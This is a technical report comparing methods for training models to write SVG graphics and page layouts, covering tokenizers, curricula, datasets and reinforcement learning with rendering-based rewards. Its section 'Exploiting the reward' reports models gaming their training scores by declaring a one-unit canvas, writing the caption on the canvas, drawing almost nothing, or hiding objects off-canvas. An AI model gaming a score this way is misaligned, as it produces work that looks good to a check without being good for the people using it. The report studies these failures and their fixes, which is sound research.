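Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, break numbers into single digits. InternSVG added 454 tokens to the vocabulary of its starting model: 55 for tags such as `<circle`, 42 for attributes such as `cx="`, 247 for whole numbers from −128 to 128, and 110 for decimals such as .4 and .41. The range contains 257 whole numbers, and the ten that were not added are probably the digits 0 to 9, which already had tokens.

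This path data comes from a SAgoge icon of a magnifying glass. It draws the first two sides of the small tilted rectangle between the lens and the handle:

```
m69.17 71.26 2.4-2.41 4.88 4.88
```

The letter m moves to a starting point, and each later pair of numbers is a step from the previous point. A tokenizer that splits numbers into digits, such as Qwen2.5's, uses one token per character here. The 19 digits, 6 decimal points, 4 spaces, minus sign and letter take 31 tokens. With the added vocabulary, each number takes two tokens, one for the whole part and one for the decimals, so −2.41 becomes −2 followed by .41. The six numbers then take 12 tokens. If the spaces and the letter still take one each, the total is 17 tokens, or 45% fewer.

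New tokens start with a disadvantage. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned during pretraining, and a new token has none. The team gave each one the average of the embeddings of its old pieces:

e_new = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n) / n

Here e₁ to e_n are the embeddings of the n pieces into which the original tokenizer would split the new token. For example, the token .41 starts as the average of the embeddings for the decimal point, the 4 and the 1. Averages ignore order, so .41 and .14 start identical and training has to separate them. But both start near other numbers, whereas a random embedding carries no meaning.

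A revised version of *InternSVG* tests both choices. The team trained three models on the same 2 million or so examples, half of the icons, illustrations and molecules from its second training stage:

| Test | Ordinary tokens | New tokens, random start | New tokens, averaged start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icons from text, FID (lower is better) | 15.8 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Icons from an image, share that render | 84.3% | 89.6% | 95.6% |
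| Icons from an image, SSIM | 0.493 | 0.741 | 0.795 |
| Illustrations from text, FID | 68.3 | 53.1 | 42.8 |
| Illustrations from an image, share that render | 50.1% | 57.4% | 75.3% |
| Illustrations from an image, SSIM | 0.331 | 0.448 | 0.578 |

The SSIM figures reflect both how many files render and how accurate the drawings are, because the team scores any file that fails to render as a black picture. If a black picture scores close to zero, dividing SSIM by the share of files that render gives a rough score for the drawings that worked. This comes to 0.58, 0.83 and 0.83 for icons, and 0.66, 0.78 and 0.77 for illustrations. By this estimate, the new tokens make the pictures more accurate, while the averaged start mainly helps more files render.

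Before this training, the starting model, InternVL3-8B, had an SSIM of 0.557 on icons, and 94.8% of its files rendered. Dividing SSIM by the render rate again gives 0.59. Training on 2 million examples with ordinary tokens therefore did not measurably improve the accuracy of copied icons, although it raised the model's score on questions about icon code from 59.5% to 79.3%. Longer training might have closed the gap, but with this amount of data, whether copying improved depended on the tokens.

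Rewriting the code to shorten it can hurt a model's performance. *UniSVG* removed commas and decimal points that it considered redundant, which cut the average file for LLaMA 3.2 from 1,077 to 694 tokens and training time from 29.6 to 17.9 hours. However, the model's combined score for copying images fell from 0.700 to 0.651. GLM-4V's score fell less, from 0.655 to 0.632. *UniSVG* attributes the drop to the altered form of the code. InternSVG's tokens avoid that problem because they regroup the characters without changing the text.

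Other systems change the representation much more. *OmniSVG* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with MMSVG-2M, a dataset of 2 million annotated drawings. They turn drawing commands and coordinates into discrete tokens, which separates a drawing's structure from its exact geometry. The 2024 model by Xing and colleagues instead writes coordinates as strings of digits, including decimals, according to Yang and colleagues.

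*SVGen* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the code as text but rewrites every shape using only moves, straight lines and curves. The model has fewer commands to learn, but its files are longer and harder to edit. For example, a circle normally needs three numbers, but drawn in the usual way as four curves it needs 26, two for the starting point and six for each curve. An editor can then no longer enlarge the circle by changing only its radius.

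In the InternSVG team's count of shapes across 6,013 icons, the human-made originals average 0.29 circles each, InternSVG's versions average 0.20, and OmniSVG's contain none. The best representation is still an open question. Xing (2026) reports that HiVG, a newer geometry-based scheme, produces more accurate drawings with shorter sequences than conventional tokenization.

### When the drawings do not fit

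A dataset can also fail because its files are too long. For a master's thesis, *Enhancing Large Language Models (LLMs) for Complex SVG Generation from Textual Descriptions*, Mashhadi (2025) generated about 1.5 million pictures with the image generator FLUX, traced them into SVG, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the results. The pictures were good, but most of the traced files were longer than 8,000 tokens, the limit for this version of Llama. Training cut them off at that limit, so the model was trained on drawings with no ending, and the attempt failed.

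An earlier set of 2,500 black silhouettes had been easier to trace, and Mashhadi had sorted those files by whether they stayed under 8,000 tokens. The larger set had more detailed pictures, which made the code longer.

SAgoge's illustrations come from almost the same process and average 8,673 tokens. InternSVG could use them, and its own illustrations average about 8,100 tokens, so its context window must be larger than Llama 3's. A generated dataset has to suit the model that will train on it, and a developer can check this with little effort by counting the tokens in a few hundred files first.

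Mashhadi then fine-tuned Llama on OmniSVG's icon dataset, after filtering the files by length. The model drew recognisable icons, such as a clock or a padlock on a folder, but often missed colours and the relations between objects. Its CLIP similarity to the requests was 0.3, which Mashhadi considers limited. That figure is hard to interpret, because SVGen's models score 0.23 to 0.24 on their own test and Mashhadi gives no score for Llama before training.

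### The same model before and after training

InternSVG combines an image encoder of 300 million parameters with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Both come from InternVL3-8B, an existing general model, so its scores show what the specialised training added:

| Test | InternVL3-8B | InternSVG | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about icon code | 59.5% | 85.1% | 77.1% |
| Icons from text, FID | 23.1 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
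| Icons from text, CLIP | 21.9 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Icons from an image, DINO | 0.812 | 0.949 | 0.915 |
| Illustrations from text, FID | 36.7 | 22.4 | 27.3 |
| Molecules from their names, FID | 33.6 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| SGP-Bench, questions about graphics code | 50.6% | 72.3% | 71.5% |

Size can't explain the gains, because the model hardly grew. Nearly all these tests come from the team that built the training data, so SGP-Bench, a test from another group, is a useful check. InternSVG improved by almost 22 percentage points on SGP-Bench, about as much as on the team's own questions, but it led Claude by less than one point, compared with eight on the team's questions.

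Claude Sonnet 4 still had a better CLIP score than InternSVG on icons. InternSVG's advantage is more that its icons look like real ones. SVGen shows the same pattern, with a much better FID than GPT-4o but a lower CLIP score. Thirty designers and front-end engineers disagreed with CLIP in that case. They ranked the outputs of four systems, and SVGen averaged 9.40 out of 10 for matching the request, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.94. SVGen's paper does not give scores for its starting models, so SVGen's lead over larger systems does not show how much the training added.

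*UniSVG* reports scores from before and after fine-tuning. Its combined score gives 90% of the weight to drawing and 10% to answering questions. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA 3.2 from 0.567 to 0.732 and Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.614 to 0.752. Claude 3.7, from February 2025, scored 0.722. Training on the same data cut the gap between the two small models by more than half, from 0.047 to 0.020.

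The model that fine-tuning starts from still matters. *UniSVG* tested this with LLaVA 1.5, whose developers first aligned its image encoder with its language model and then trained it to follow general instructions. Fine-tuning on SVG produced a score of 0.689 when it began after the first step and 0.672 when it began after both, so the general instruction training seems to have hurt slightly. Switching to a newer language model, LLaMA 3.1, made a larger difference, raising the score from 0.689 to 0.731.

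Training on a large SVG dataset does not guarantee good drawings from text. On InternSVG's icon test, the smaller OmniSVG model, which InternSVG lists at 3 billion parameters, had an FID of 28.3, worse than the 23.1 of InternVL3-8B, which had no specialised training. OmniSVG was much better at copying images, with an SSIM of 0.756 against 0.557. These comparisons cannot separate the effects of OmniSVG's tokens, dataset and starting model.

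### Easy drawings first, or a better balance?

A curriculum trains a model on easy examples before hard ones. InternSVG's first stage uses 9.6 million examples of icons and molecules. The second uses about 4.1 million examples of all four kinds, including 1 million from illustrations. To test the curriculum, the team trained another model on the data from both stages at once.

In the merged run, the FID for illustrations rose from 22.4 to 68.6, and the DINO score for copying them fell from 0.924 to 0.830. Icons changed far less. Their FID rose from 8.7 to 10.9, and their CLIP score improved slightly. Wang, Yin and colleagues credit the two-stage order, which they say reduces data imbalance and moves from simple drawings to complex ones.

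The token experiment helps separate these explanations. Illustrations make up about 7% of the merged data and about 25% of the second-stage data. The model with new tokens and an averaged start trained only on second-stage data, so it had the 25% share without an easy first stage. Although it trained on half as many illustrations as the merged run and about a seventh of the total data, its FID on illustrations was far better, at 42.8 compared with 68.6. Balance therefore seems to account for much of the benefit. The further improvement to 22.4 could come from the first stage, from twice as many illustrations, or from both.

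SVGen collected about 500,000 icons from Iconfont, four fifths of them in a single colour, and expanded them into SVG-1M, a dataset of about 1 million pairs of text and SVG code. It sorted the icons by colour and by complexity, measured by the number of drawing commands. The training curriculum makes one pass each over the simple and complex single-colour icons, then three passes each over the simple and complex multicoloured icons. The last stage makes three passes over 65,745 multicoloured icons paired with written drawing steps.

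The ablation covers two models with 3 billion parameters each, scored here by FID:

| Training | StarCoder2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples at once | 39.4 | 53.5 |
| Curriculum, without drawing steps | 34.9 | 42.4 |
| Full system | 30.5 | 30.7 |

All 1,143 test icons are multicoloured, but multicoloured icons make up only about a fifth of SVG-1M. The curriculum puts the multicoloured training icons last and repeats them three times, which also makes the training more like the test. A cleaner comparison would shuffle the order but keep the same number of passes over each icon. Without that comparison, the schedule helped, but it is unclear whether the easy-to-hard order was the reason.

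StarCoder2's developers left SVG out of its code collection, but the model matched Qwen2.5 in the full system and did better without the curriculum. Fine-tuning can evidently make up for much of the missing SVG in a model already trained on other code. The test did not include a version of StarCoder2 with SVG in its pretraining data, so it does not show whether that would have helped further.

### Captions, tasks and the amount of data

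The written drawing steps in SVGen are a form of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. GPT-4o broke each icon into two to six steps, such as drawing a red rectangle with a triangle on top for an open envelope, and people checked and corrected the steps. The SVG code comes after the steps, so the model has a plan in words before it writes coordinates, which should help most with icons made of several parts.

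In the last two rows of the table, the benefit is 4.4 points of FID for StarCoder2 and 11.7 for Qwen2.5. Those figures probably overstate the effect of the steps alone, because the extra stage also gives the model three more passes over complex drawings, and the full system, as the paper describes it, includes a short round of reinforcement learning. Neither SVGen nor InternSVG trains a model on the same drawings with poorer captions, so neither measures the value of caption quality.

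Combining tasks helped InternSVG. The team took 100,000 icons and trained separate models on drawing, answering questions and editing, then on combinations of these:

| Training tasks | Icons from text, FID | Questions about code | Editing, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 15.5 | – | – |
| Questions only | – | 62.9% | – |
| Editing only | – | – | 42.1 |
| Drawing and questions | 12.9 | 75.1% | – |
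| Drawing and editing | 13.8 | – | 49.5 |
| All of them | 12.4 | 75.4% | 54.6 |

PSNR measures how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel, and higher is better. The largest effect is on question answering. Training on questions and descriptions alone barely improved on the untrained model's score of 59.5%, while adding drawing tasks raised the score by 12 points, probably because writing SVG teaches a model what the code does. But the combined models also trained on more examples (up to 500,000, compared with 200,000 for drawing alone), so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than the variety of tasks.

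Training barely improved image copying in this experiment. The model trained on every task had a DINO score of 0.814, and the untrained one had 0.812. A hundred thousand icons seem too few to improve image copying, at least with these settings, though they were enough to improve drawing from text.

Training on icons also helps the model copy other kinds of drawings. In another test, the team trained a version of InternSVG only on copying icons and then had it copy diagrams of molecules, which were absent from its fine-tuning data. The DINO score rose from 0.865 in the starting model to 0.930. The full InternSVG, which had trained on molecules, reached 0.994. Icons alone therefore gave about half of the improvement, so the model had learned something general about turning pictures into code.

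No experiment in *InternSVG* varies only the amount of data. The closest comparison is between the model trained on 2 million examples in the token experiment and the final model, trained on about 13.7 million. For icons, the final model scored modestly higher, rising from 80.8% to 85.1% on questions and from 0.937 to 0.949 in DINO. For illustrations, FID improved from 42.8 to 22.4. Performance had apparently come close to a plateau on simple drawings but not on complex ones, although the final model also benefited from a two-stage schedule.

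More data may also do little for a model whose design limits it. *DuetSVG* (2025) introduces a model that generates an ordinary image alongside the SVG code, as a visual guide. Its developers report that a larger dataset improved it substantially but helped other methods little at drawing from text. When they fine-tuned OmniSVG further, its FID fell from 28.3 to 25.0, but its CLIP score rose only from 21.7 to 21.8. The developers may have tuned rival systems less carefully than their own. Even so, the small change in CLIP suggests that OmniSVG's weakness in following requests was not mainly due to a shortage of drawings.

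## What does reward from the rendered image add?

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce SVG code without taking the resulting picture into account. Reinforcement learning can add a reward based on the rendered picture, and in four sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 this improved models that had already gone through supervised training. The gains are somewhat smaller when the test uses a different scorer from the one used in training.

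### The gap that supervised training leaves

Next-token loss penalises harmless departures from the reference file, and it can also give very little weight to a serious error. For example, the bicycle's floating front wheel in the first section would count as one wrong number in a file of a few hundred tokens.

A second mismatch between training and use is that the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens in the reference file during supervised training, but continues from its own output, including any mistakes, when it draws on its own. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, report that models trained this way drift on complex images and sometimes repeat the same commands until they reach the length limit.

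Ordinary training can't use the error in the picture directly. It relies on calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error, but a language model's output is made of whole tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts. Some older programs do use this calculation to adjust drawings, but they work on the coordinates of a fixed set of shapes, not on text. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only a score for each finished drawing.

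### One training step

The experiments here all use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in 2024. A training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several drawings for the same request, picking tokens partly at random so that the drawings differ.
2. A renderer turns each file into a picture.
3. A program scores each picture. Files that don't render usually get zero.
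4. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
5. Training makes the tokens of above-average drawings more probable and those of below-average drawings less probable.

The comparison in step 4 gives each drawing a number called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / sd

Here r_i is the score of drawing i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If four drawings score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is √0.05 ≈ 0.224, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every token in a drawing gets the same advantage, so a well-placed wheel in a bad drawing becomes less probable too. Such errors tend to cancel out over many drawings.

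If all four drawings had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Larger groups are more likely to contain drawings with different scores, and Rodriguez and colleagues got steadily better results as they raised the group size from 8 to 64.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce exactly the same four advantages as the scores above, although such small differences may be noise in the scorer. Rodriguez and colleagues only subtract the mean, so their method would give a group with such close scores much less influence.

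The update also limits how far the model can move in one step. For each token, training raises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 earns credit, but raising it further earns nothing more. The team behind *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* found that these limits left its model writing highly repetitive drawings. Loosening the upper limit to 1.28, so that promising but unusual tokens could gain probability faster, restored the variety.

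Many versions add a penalty for straying from the model that supervised training produced. Rodriguez and colleagues dropped the penalty because the reward then kept rising for longer and training needed less compute.

### How much it adds after supervised training

Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to copy an image as SVG code. They first used supervised training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, with three passes over 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG files. The reinforcement learning stage used only about 16,000 images, but the model drew each one 64 times, producing about a million drawings. Based on the team's account of its hardware, supervised training took about 256 GPU-days and reinforcement learning about 96.

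The reward combines three kinds of score. The first compares the pixels of the rendered and reference images, with a variant that compares only their edges. The second, DreamSim, uses neural networks to measure how similar the images look. The third penalises code that is much longer than the reference code.

On 500 complex drawings, reinforcement learning cut the pixel error from 8.60 to 4.01. The supervised model's files averaged about 2,800 tokens longer than the references, compared with about 250 after reinforcement learning. VTracer, the tracing program that InternSVG's team used, had a similar error of 4.25, but its files were 12,900 tokens too long. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an error of 16.92, so the supervised model's error was about half of GPT-4o's even before reinforcement learning.

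He, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked on a harder kind of copying, turning diagrams from scientific papers into editable code. Their VFIG models, published in March, start from Qwen3-VL with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini-3-Flash compares the rendered image with the original diagram and scores four things: whether all the elements are present, whether the layout matches, whether the arrows connect the right things, and whether the text and styling are correct. The reward is the average of the four scores. They chose this over pixel comparison because a misplaced arrow changes few pixels but can change the meaning of a diagram.

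Drawing from text has no target picture, so the reward has to compare the drawing with the request. Xing, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-SVG*, also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first taught it to write a plan in six stages, from the overall concept to the coordinates and colours, before writing the code. The reward is

R = 0.1 × plan + 0.1 × renders + 0.6 × CLIP + 0.2 × HPSv2

The first term checks only that the plan has the right section markers, not that it makes sense. HPSv2 is a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Reinforcement learning with 2,000 prompts and groups of eight drawings raised the share of files that rendered from 89.0% to 99.8%.

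*GVR-Coder* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, July 2026) presents models that turn meeting notes and office documents into diagrams. They have 14 and 32 billion parameters, which is above this report's limit for "small". Gemini-3-Pro checks each diagram for six kinds of defect, such as overlapping elements or text that overflows its box, and the visual part of the reward falls by one sixth for each defect it finds.

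The table compares each model before and after reinforcement learning. Each model's first row shows a measure that was part of the reward, and its second row shows one that was not.

| Model | Measure | Supervised only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues, 7B | Pixel error (lower is better) | 8.60 | 4.01 |
| | LPIPS × 100 (lower is better) | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| Reason-SVG, 7B | CLIP | 0.310 | 0.345 |
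| | Accuracy as rated by people, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.53 |
| VFIG, 4B | Score from Gemini-3-Flash, out of 100 | 71.5 | 78.2 |
| | Score from GPT-5.2, out of 100 | 84.7 | 87.5 |
| GVR-Coder, 14B | Diagrams without defects, according to Gemini-3-Pro | 57% | 65% |
| | Diagrams without defects, according to GPT-5.2 | 58% | 64% |

Every measure improved, including those outside the reward. VFIG closed 24% of the gap to a perfect score when judged by Gemini and 18% when judged by GPT-5.2. Its gain in points was much smaller under GPT-5.2, which gave higher scores to begin with.

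VFIG's scores appear to cover only the files that rendered. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 91.5 on the same test although only 90.2% of its files rendered, which would be impossible if failures counted as zero. VFIG's improvement in quality is therefore in addition to the rise in its render rate from 88.4% to 95.2%.

These comparisons show the effect of the whole second stage, not of the reward alone. The second stage also adds computing and sometimes uses different data. Rodriguez and colleagues trained it on complex drawings of more than 500 tokens, and their test has the same minimum length. Xu and colleagues used 8,000 hard examples. Extra supervised training on the same examples might have produced some of the benefit. VFIG avoids the difference in data because its second stage reuses examples from its supervised training, but that stage still adds computing.

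The benefit also varied with the type of request. For the 14-billion-parameter GVR-Coder, the share of defect-free diagrams rose from 42% to 74% on requests from open-ended conversations, but only from 52.5% to 56.6% on requests with strict layout rules. GVR-Coder can reach about 96% overall, but that figure includes help from other models while it draws: in up to three rounds, Gemini-3-Pro points out defects and another model repairs them.

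Rodriguez and colleagues got mixed results on emoji, fonts and icons, three kinds of drawing absent from both training stages. DINO similarity improved for all three, but SSIM fell for each, from 81.9 to 73.9 for emoji. Pixel error improved for emoji and fonts but got worse for icons. The team points out that icons often consist of thin lines on white, where a small shift changes many pixels even if the shape looks right.

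### Learning to draw without example drawings

A reward based on the picture makes it possible to skip supervised SVG training altogether. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* tested this in September 2025 with Qwen-2.5-7B, a model that handles only text. The team gave it about 95,000 captions, half describing photographs and half describing illustrations, and never showed it the SVG code for any of them. The reward was

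r = r_format × (cos(t, v) + 1) / 2

Here r_format is 1 if the file renders and follows the required answer format, and 0 otherwise. SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, converts the caption into a list of numbers t and the picture into a list of numbers v. The cosine measures how closely t and v point in the same direction.

After 750 training steps, or about one pass through the captions, the model's score on a composition test rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. The prompts specify the colours, positions and numbers of objects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the results. GPT-4o scored 48.3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 84.8 when it reasoned before answering. The gain is uncertain by a few points because the model's score varied between 56 and 61 over the last few checkpoints, and the reported score is near the top of that range.

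Rodriguez and colleagues got a smaller improvement from a similar experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on photograph captions, with a yes-or-no verdict from a 7-billion-parameter vision model as the reward. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on such captions, as judged by a larger model from the same family as the vision model, rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. Training on icon captions raised its accuracy on icons from 3.77 to 4.13. Reinforcement learning didn't help a 3-billion-parameter model, which the team attributes to its weak grasp of SVG. Size alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since a Qwen2.5 model of that size learned to draw from captions with the SigLIP reward.

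Skipping the supervised stage hurts more when the task is to copy an image. When Rodriguez and colleagues did so, reinforcement learning cut the pixel error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 23.10 to 14.23, but supervised training alone reached 8.60. Many different drawings can fit a caption, so even an untrained model's attempts will vary in quality, and reinforcement learning can learn from those differences. An exact copy needs long, precise code that an untrained model is unlikely to produce by chance. For accurate copying, at least, rendering rewards supplement the datasets described earlier but don't replace them.

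Evidence on whether written plans help is mixed. When Xing and colleagues removed planning from both stages, Reason-SVG's CLIP score fell from 0.345 to 0.304. In the caption experiment, writing out reasoning before the drawing made almost no difference. The model in that experiment already wrote a comment before each part of a drawing, so its code may have served as the plan. Reason-SVG was also trained on 10,000 worked examples of planning, whereas the other model had none.

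### Exploiting the reward

A model trained on a score learns whatever raises that score, whether or not the drawing improves. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues at first rendered each drawing at the size given in its own code. Their model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit, which raised its scores by shrinking both the drawing and the target image until there was almost nothing left to compare. They fixed this by always rendering at the size of the target image.

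Their length reward caused a different failure. It was

R_length = 1 − (max(0, L − L_ref/2) / L_ref)²

where L is the length of the model's code and L_ref that of the reference. For a reference of 1,000 tokens, a file of the same length earns 0.75 and a file of 500 tokens earns 1. The model's drawings kept getting shorter until its output became unusable. Giving this term a weight of only 0.1 early in training, then raising it gradually, solved the problem.

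Rodriguez and colleagues also saw a model write the caption on the canvas instead of drawing what it described, and they now strip text elements before rendering. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* gives zero reward to any drawing that contains a text element. For diagrams, Xu and colleagues warn that a model can take a subtler shortcut by drawing very little, since a nearly empty diagram has few defects. They add a second reward that reaches its maximum when a diagram has at least 80% as many shapes as the reference. If the reference has 50 shapes, a diagram with 20 earns half of that maximum.

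The model trained on captions learned to draw objects partly outside the canvas, such as a whole elephant with only part of it visible. This quirk is harder to classify because the picture looks neatly framed and the reward depends only on the picture, but someone editing the file would find the hidden parts.

Biases are harder to remove than tricks because they don't look like failures. When the same team used CLIP as the reward, the model favoured plain colours such as red and blue, but with SigLIP it favoured muted greys and greens. The captions and the starting model were the same, so the difference came from the scorer.

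The problem is most serious when the same network provides both the reward and the test score. Xing and colleagues use the same version of CLIP for both, and they also use HPSv2 for both. In ablations, when they left the CLIP term out of the reward, the CLIP score fell from 0.310 before reinforcement learning to 0.289 after it. When they left out the HPSv2 term, the HPSv2 score fell from 19.50 to 18.25. Each score improved only when it was part of the reward, so neither can show by itself that the drawings got better.

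The better evidence comes from 19 people with design backgrounds who rated drawings for 50 prompts without knowing which system had made them. Reinforcement learning raised the average rating for accuracy by 0.58 points and the average rating for visual appeal from 3.70 to 4.42. The study is small, but the raters had no part in the reward and noticed a clear improvement.

VFIG tests for favouritism by training one model with Gemini as the judge and another with GPT, then having both judges score both models. The model trained with Gemini scored higher with both judges, by 75.9 to 73.9 with Gemini and 85.0 to 83.1 with GPT. The paper concludes that favouritism can't explain the gains. That seems right for the simplest kind, in which a judge prefers drawings from the model it helped train, but the two judges could still share a bias.

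People also ranked VFIG with reinforcement learning above VFIG without it on 198 figures from highly cited papers outside the training data. They ranked the version with reinforcement learning above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (early 2026) but below GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro (both 2025).

The gain is smaller when fixed rules, rather than a neural network, do the scoring. VFIG uses such rules on 500 diagrams generated with known shapes and arrows, checking each copy for the right labels, colours, positions and connections. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.618 to 0.638 and reduced the number of failed files from 24 to 15. If failed files scored zero, this reduction accounts for more than half of the gain. The rules can misjudge unusual but valid code, so the true improvement may be larger, but most of the model's performance on this test came from the supervised stage.

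Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 rescore their diagrams. By the scores of each, the share of diagrams without defects rose by six percentage points, compared with eight by the scores of Gemini-3-Pro, which had supplied the reward. On a test of 320 diagrams, that two-point difference could be chance.

Combining several rewards should reduce the harm from any one reward's bias, but the evidence is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that every combination worked about equally well, with pixel errors between 4.50 and 4.90. Training on DreamSim alone reduced the pixel error almost as much as training on pixels, which is good evidence that the copies really improved. In VFIG, adding pixel scores to Gemini's four ratings lowered both judges' scores by more than two points.

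### New skill or greater reliability?

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to draw things it could not draw before, or it could make the model produce its best work more often. In a best-of-N test, a model makes N attempts and only the best one counts. If the model from before reinforcement learning catches up within a few hundred attempts, the training mainly improved reliability. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics in 2025, where the gap closed after 100 to 1,000 attempts.

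The researchers who ran the caption experiment repeated this test for drawing. Later versions of their model did better than an early version at every number of attempts, although the lead shrank as the number grew. By extending the curves with straight lines, they estimated that the early version would need between 1 million and 100 million attempts to catch up. They concluded that reinforcement learning had really changed the model's ability.

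The result is suggestive, but the exact crossing point is unreliable because it is an extrapolation. The test also used the SigLIP score, which was the training reward. If a model learned to use the muted colours that SigLIP scores highly, its whole curve would rise even if the shapes were no better. Repeating the test with people or a different judge would help show whether the shapes improved.

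The model seems to have learned mostly to make better use of elements it already knew. It kept to the same few shapes, such as rectangles, circles and paths, but used more of them and placed them better. Early in training it built a motorcycle from four parts, and later from eight. It also began adding details that nobody had asked for, such as sprinkles on a cake. However, the score for drawing the right number of objects peaked at 60.0 after 360 steps and had fallen to 51.4 by step 780. The SigLIP reward probably depends little on an exact count, so further training did little to preserve this skill.

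VFIG offers clearer evidence of improved reliability. After supervised training on easy and then complex diagrams, 93.3% of the 4-billion-parameter model's files rendered, compared with 74.9% when it trained on everything at once. Reinforcement learning raised both to 97.0%. The model trained in stages still scored higher on drawing quality, 74.1 to 71.6 according to Gemini, and kept most of the advantage it had before reinforcement learning.

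## Does the same approach work for page and poster layout?

Small models can learn layout from curated data and geometric rewards, much as they learn to draw vector graphics. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters often arranged pages and posters better than much larger general-purpose models. The evidence is weaker than for SVG because poster datasets are small and automatic scores miss much of what makes a design good.

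### The task, with three boxes

In the simplest version of the task, the model receives a canvas size and a list of elements and writes a box for each element. Content-aware layout adds a background picture, and the boxes must not cover its important part, called the salient region. *From Pixels to Policies* (Li, Petrangeli and colleagues, 2026) presents LaySPA, a system that describes the salient region to the model as one more box in the text, so the model can avoid covering a face or a product without taking the picture as input.

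Suppose a poster 600 units wide and 800 high shows a bottle in a box at x=150, y=300 that is 300 units wide and 300 high. Here are a first attempt at placing three elements and a corrected version:

```
            size         first attempt     corrected
logo        120 × 60     x=60,  y=40       x=240, y=40
headline    400 × 120    x=100, y=80       x=100, y=130
text        360 × 120    x=150, y=560      x=120, y=640
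```

In the first attempt, the logo and the headline share an area of 80 × 20 = 1,600 square units, and the text covers a strip of the bottle measuring 300 × 40 = 12,000. The correction removes both overlaps. LaySPA turns each overlap into a score:

S = 1 − shared area / (area of box 1 + area of box 2 − shared area)

The fraction is the intersection over union, or IoU, which is 0 for separate boxes and 1 for identical ones. The logo and headline score 1 − 1,600 / 53,600 = 0.97, and the text and bottle score 0.90. After the correction, both pairs score 1. When one box is much smaller than the other, overlap lowers the score only slightly. If the whole logo lay on top of the headline, the score would still be 0.85.

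For alignment, the centres of the three boxes are at first 180, 0 and 30 units from the vertical midline of the poster, an average of 70. After the correction, all three are on the line. LaySPA's own alignment score hardly changes, though. It is a weighted average of two parts:

A_canvas = 1 − (average distance from box centres to canvas centre) / (canvas diagonal)

A_elements = 1 − (Var(x) + Var(y)) / 2

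Here x and y are the positions of the box centres as fractions of the canvas width and height, and Var is their variance. The correction raises A_canvas from 0.714 to 0.720 and A_elements from 0.941 to 0.942. Both formulas penalise vertical as well as horizontal spread, and the correction moved the text further down. Three overlapping boxes, all centred on the middle of the poster, would get the best possible alignment score.

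LaySPA's reward has other terms that prevent this, including one for overlap and one for spreading elements across the canvas. But these terms can also conflict with good design. One rewards even vertical spacing, and on this poster, moving the headline halfway between the logo and the text would make it overlap the bottle.

### Format, starting model or data?

*Smaller But Better* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LGGPT, a layout model built from GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model released in 2019. Earlier systems often wrote layouts as web code, such as `<div style="left:200px;top:700px;width:200px;height:50px">` for a button. LGGPT uses short strings closer to `button 200 700 200 50`, which leave out the repeated markup.

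A single input template covers several tasks and kinds of layout, so one model can train on all of them. Later researchers adopted five of these tasks: creating a layout from nothing, choosing sizes and positions for listed elements, choosing positions when the sizes are known, completing a partial layout, and repairing a layout with disturbed coordinates. *Smaller But Better* reports that LGGPT beat earlier systems based on models with 7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

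*LayoutGPT*, from 2023, instead uses CSS, the web's styling language, and gives large models example layouts in the prompt rather than training them further. The usual argument for web formats is that models have seen a lot of web code in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless got better results from short strings than from HTML. These findings are compatible because a model that hasn't been fine-tuned depends on formats it already knows, whereas fine-tuning can teach it a new format and then benefit from the shorter sequences.

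A compact format is not enough by itself. In *OmniDocLayout*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept LGGPT's style of format but started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model a third the size of LGGPT. They first trained it on about a million pages from 36 public sources, including textbooks, magazines and slides. A document-parsing program drew most of the boxes and gave them broad labels such as "text" or "table". The team then fine-tuned the model on a small set with finer labels, which included about 600 training pages for newspapers.

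The table shows results for newspaper layouts created from nothing. Lower FID is better, and overlap should be close to that of real pages.

| Model | Training pages | FID | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGGPT, 1.5B | Newspapers | 154.2 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Newspapers | 43.0 | 8.308 |
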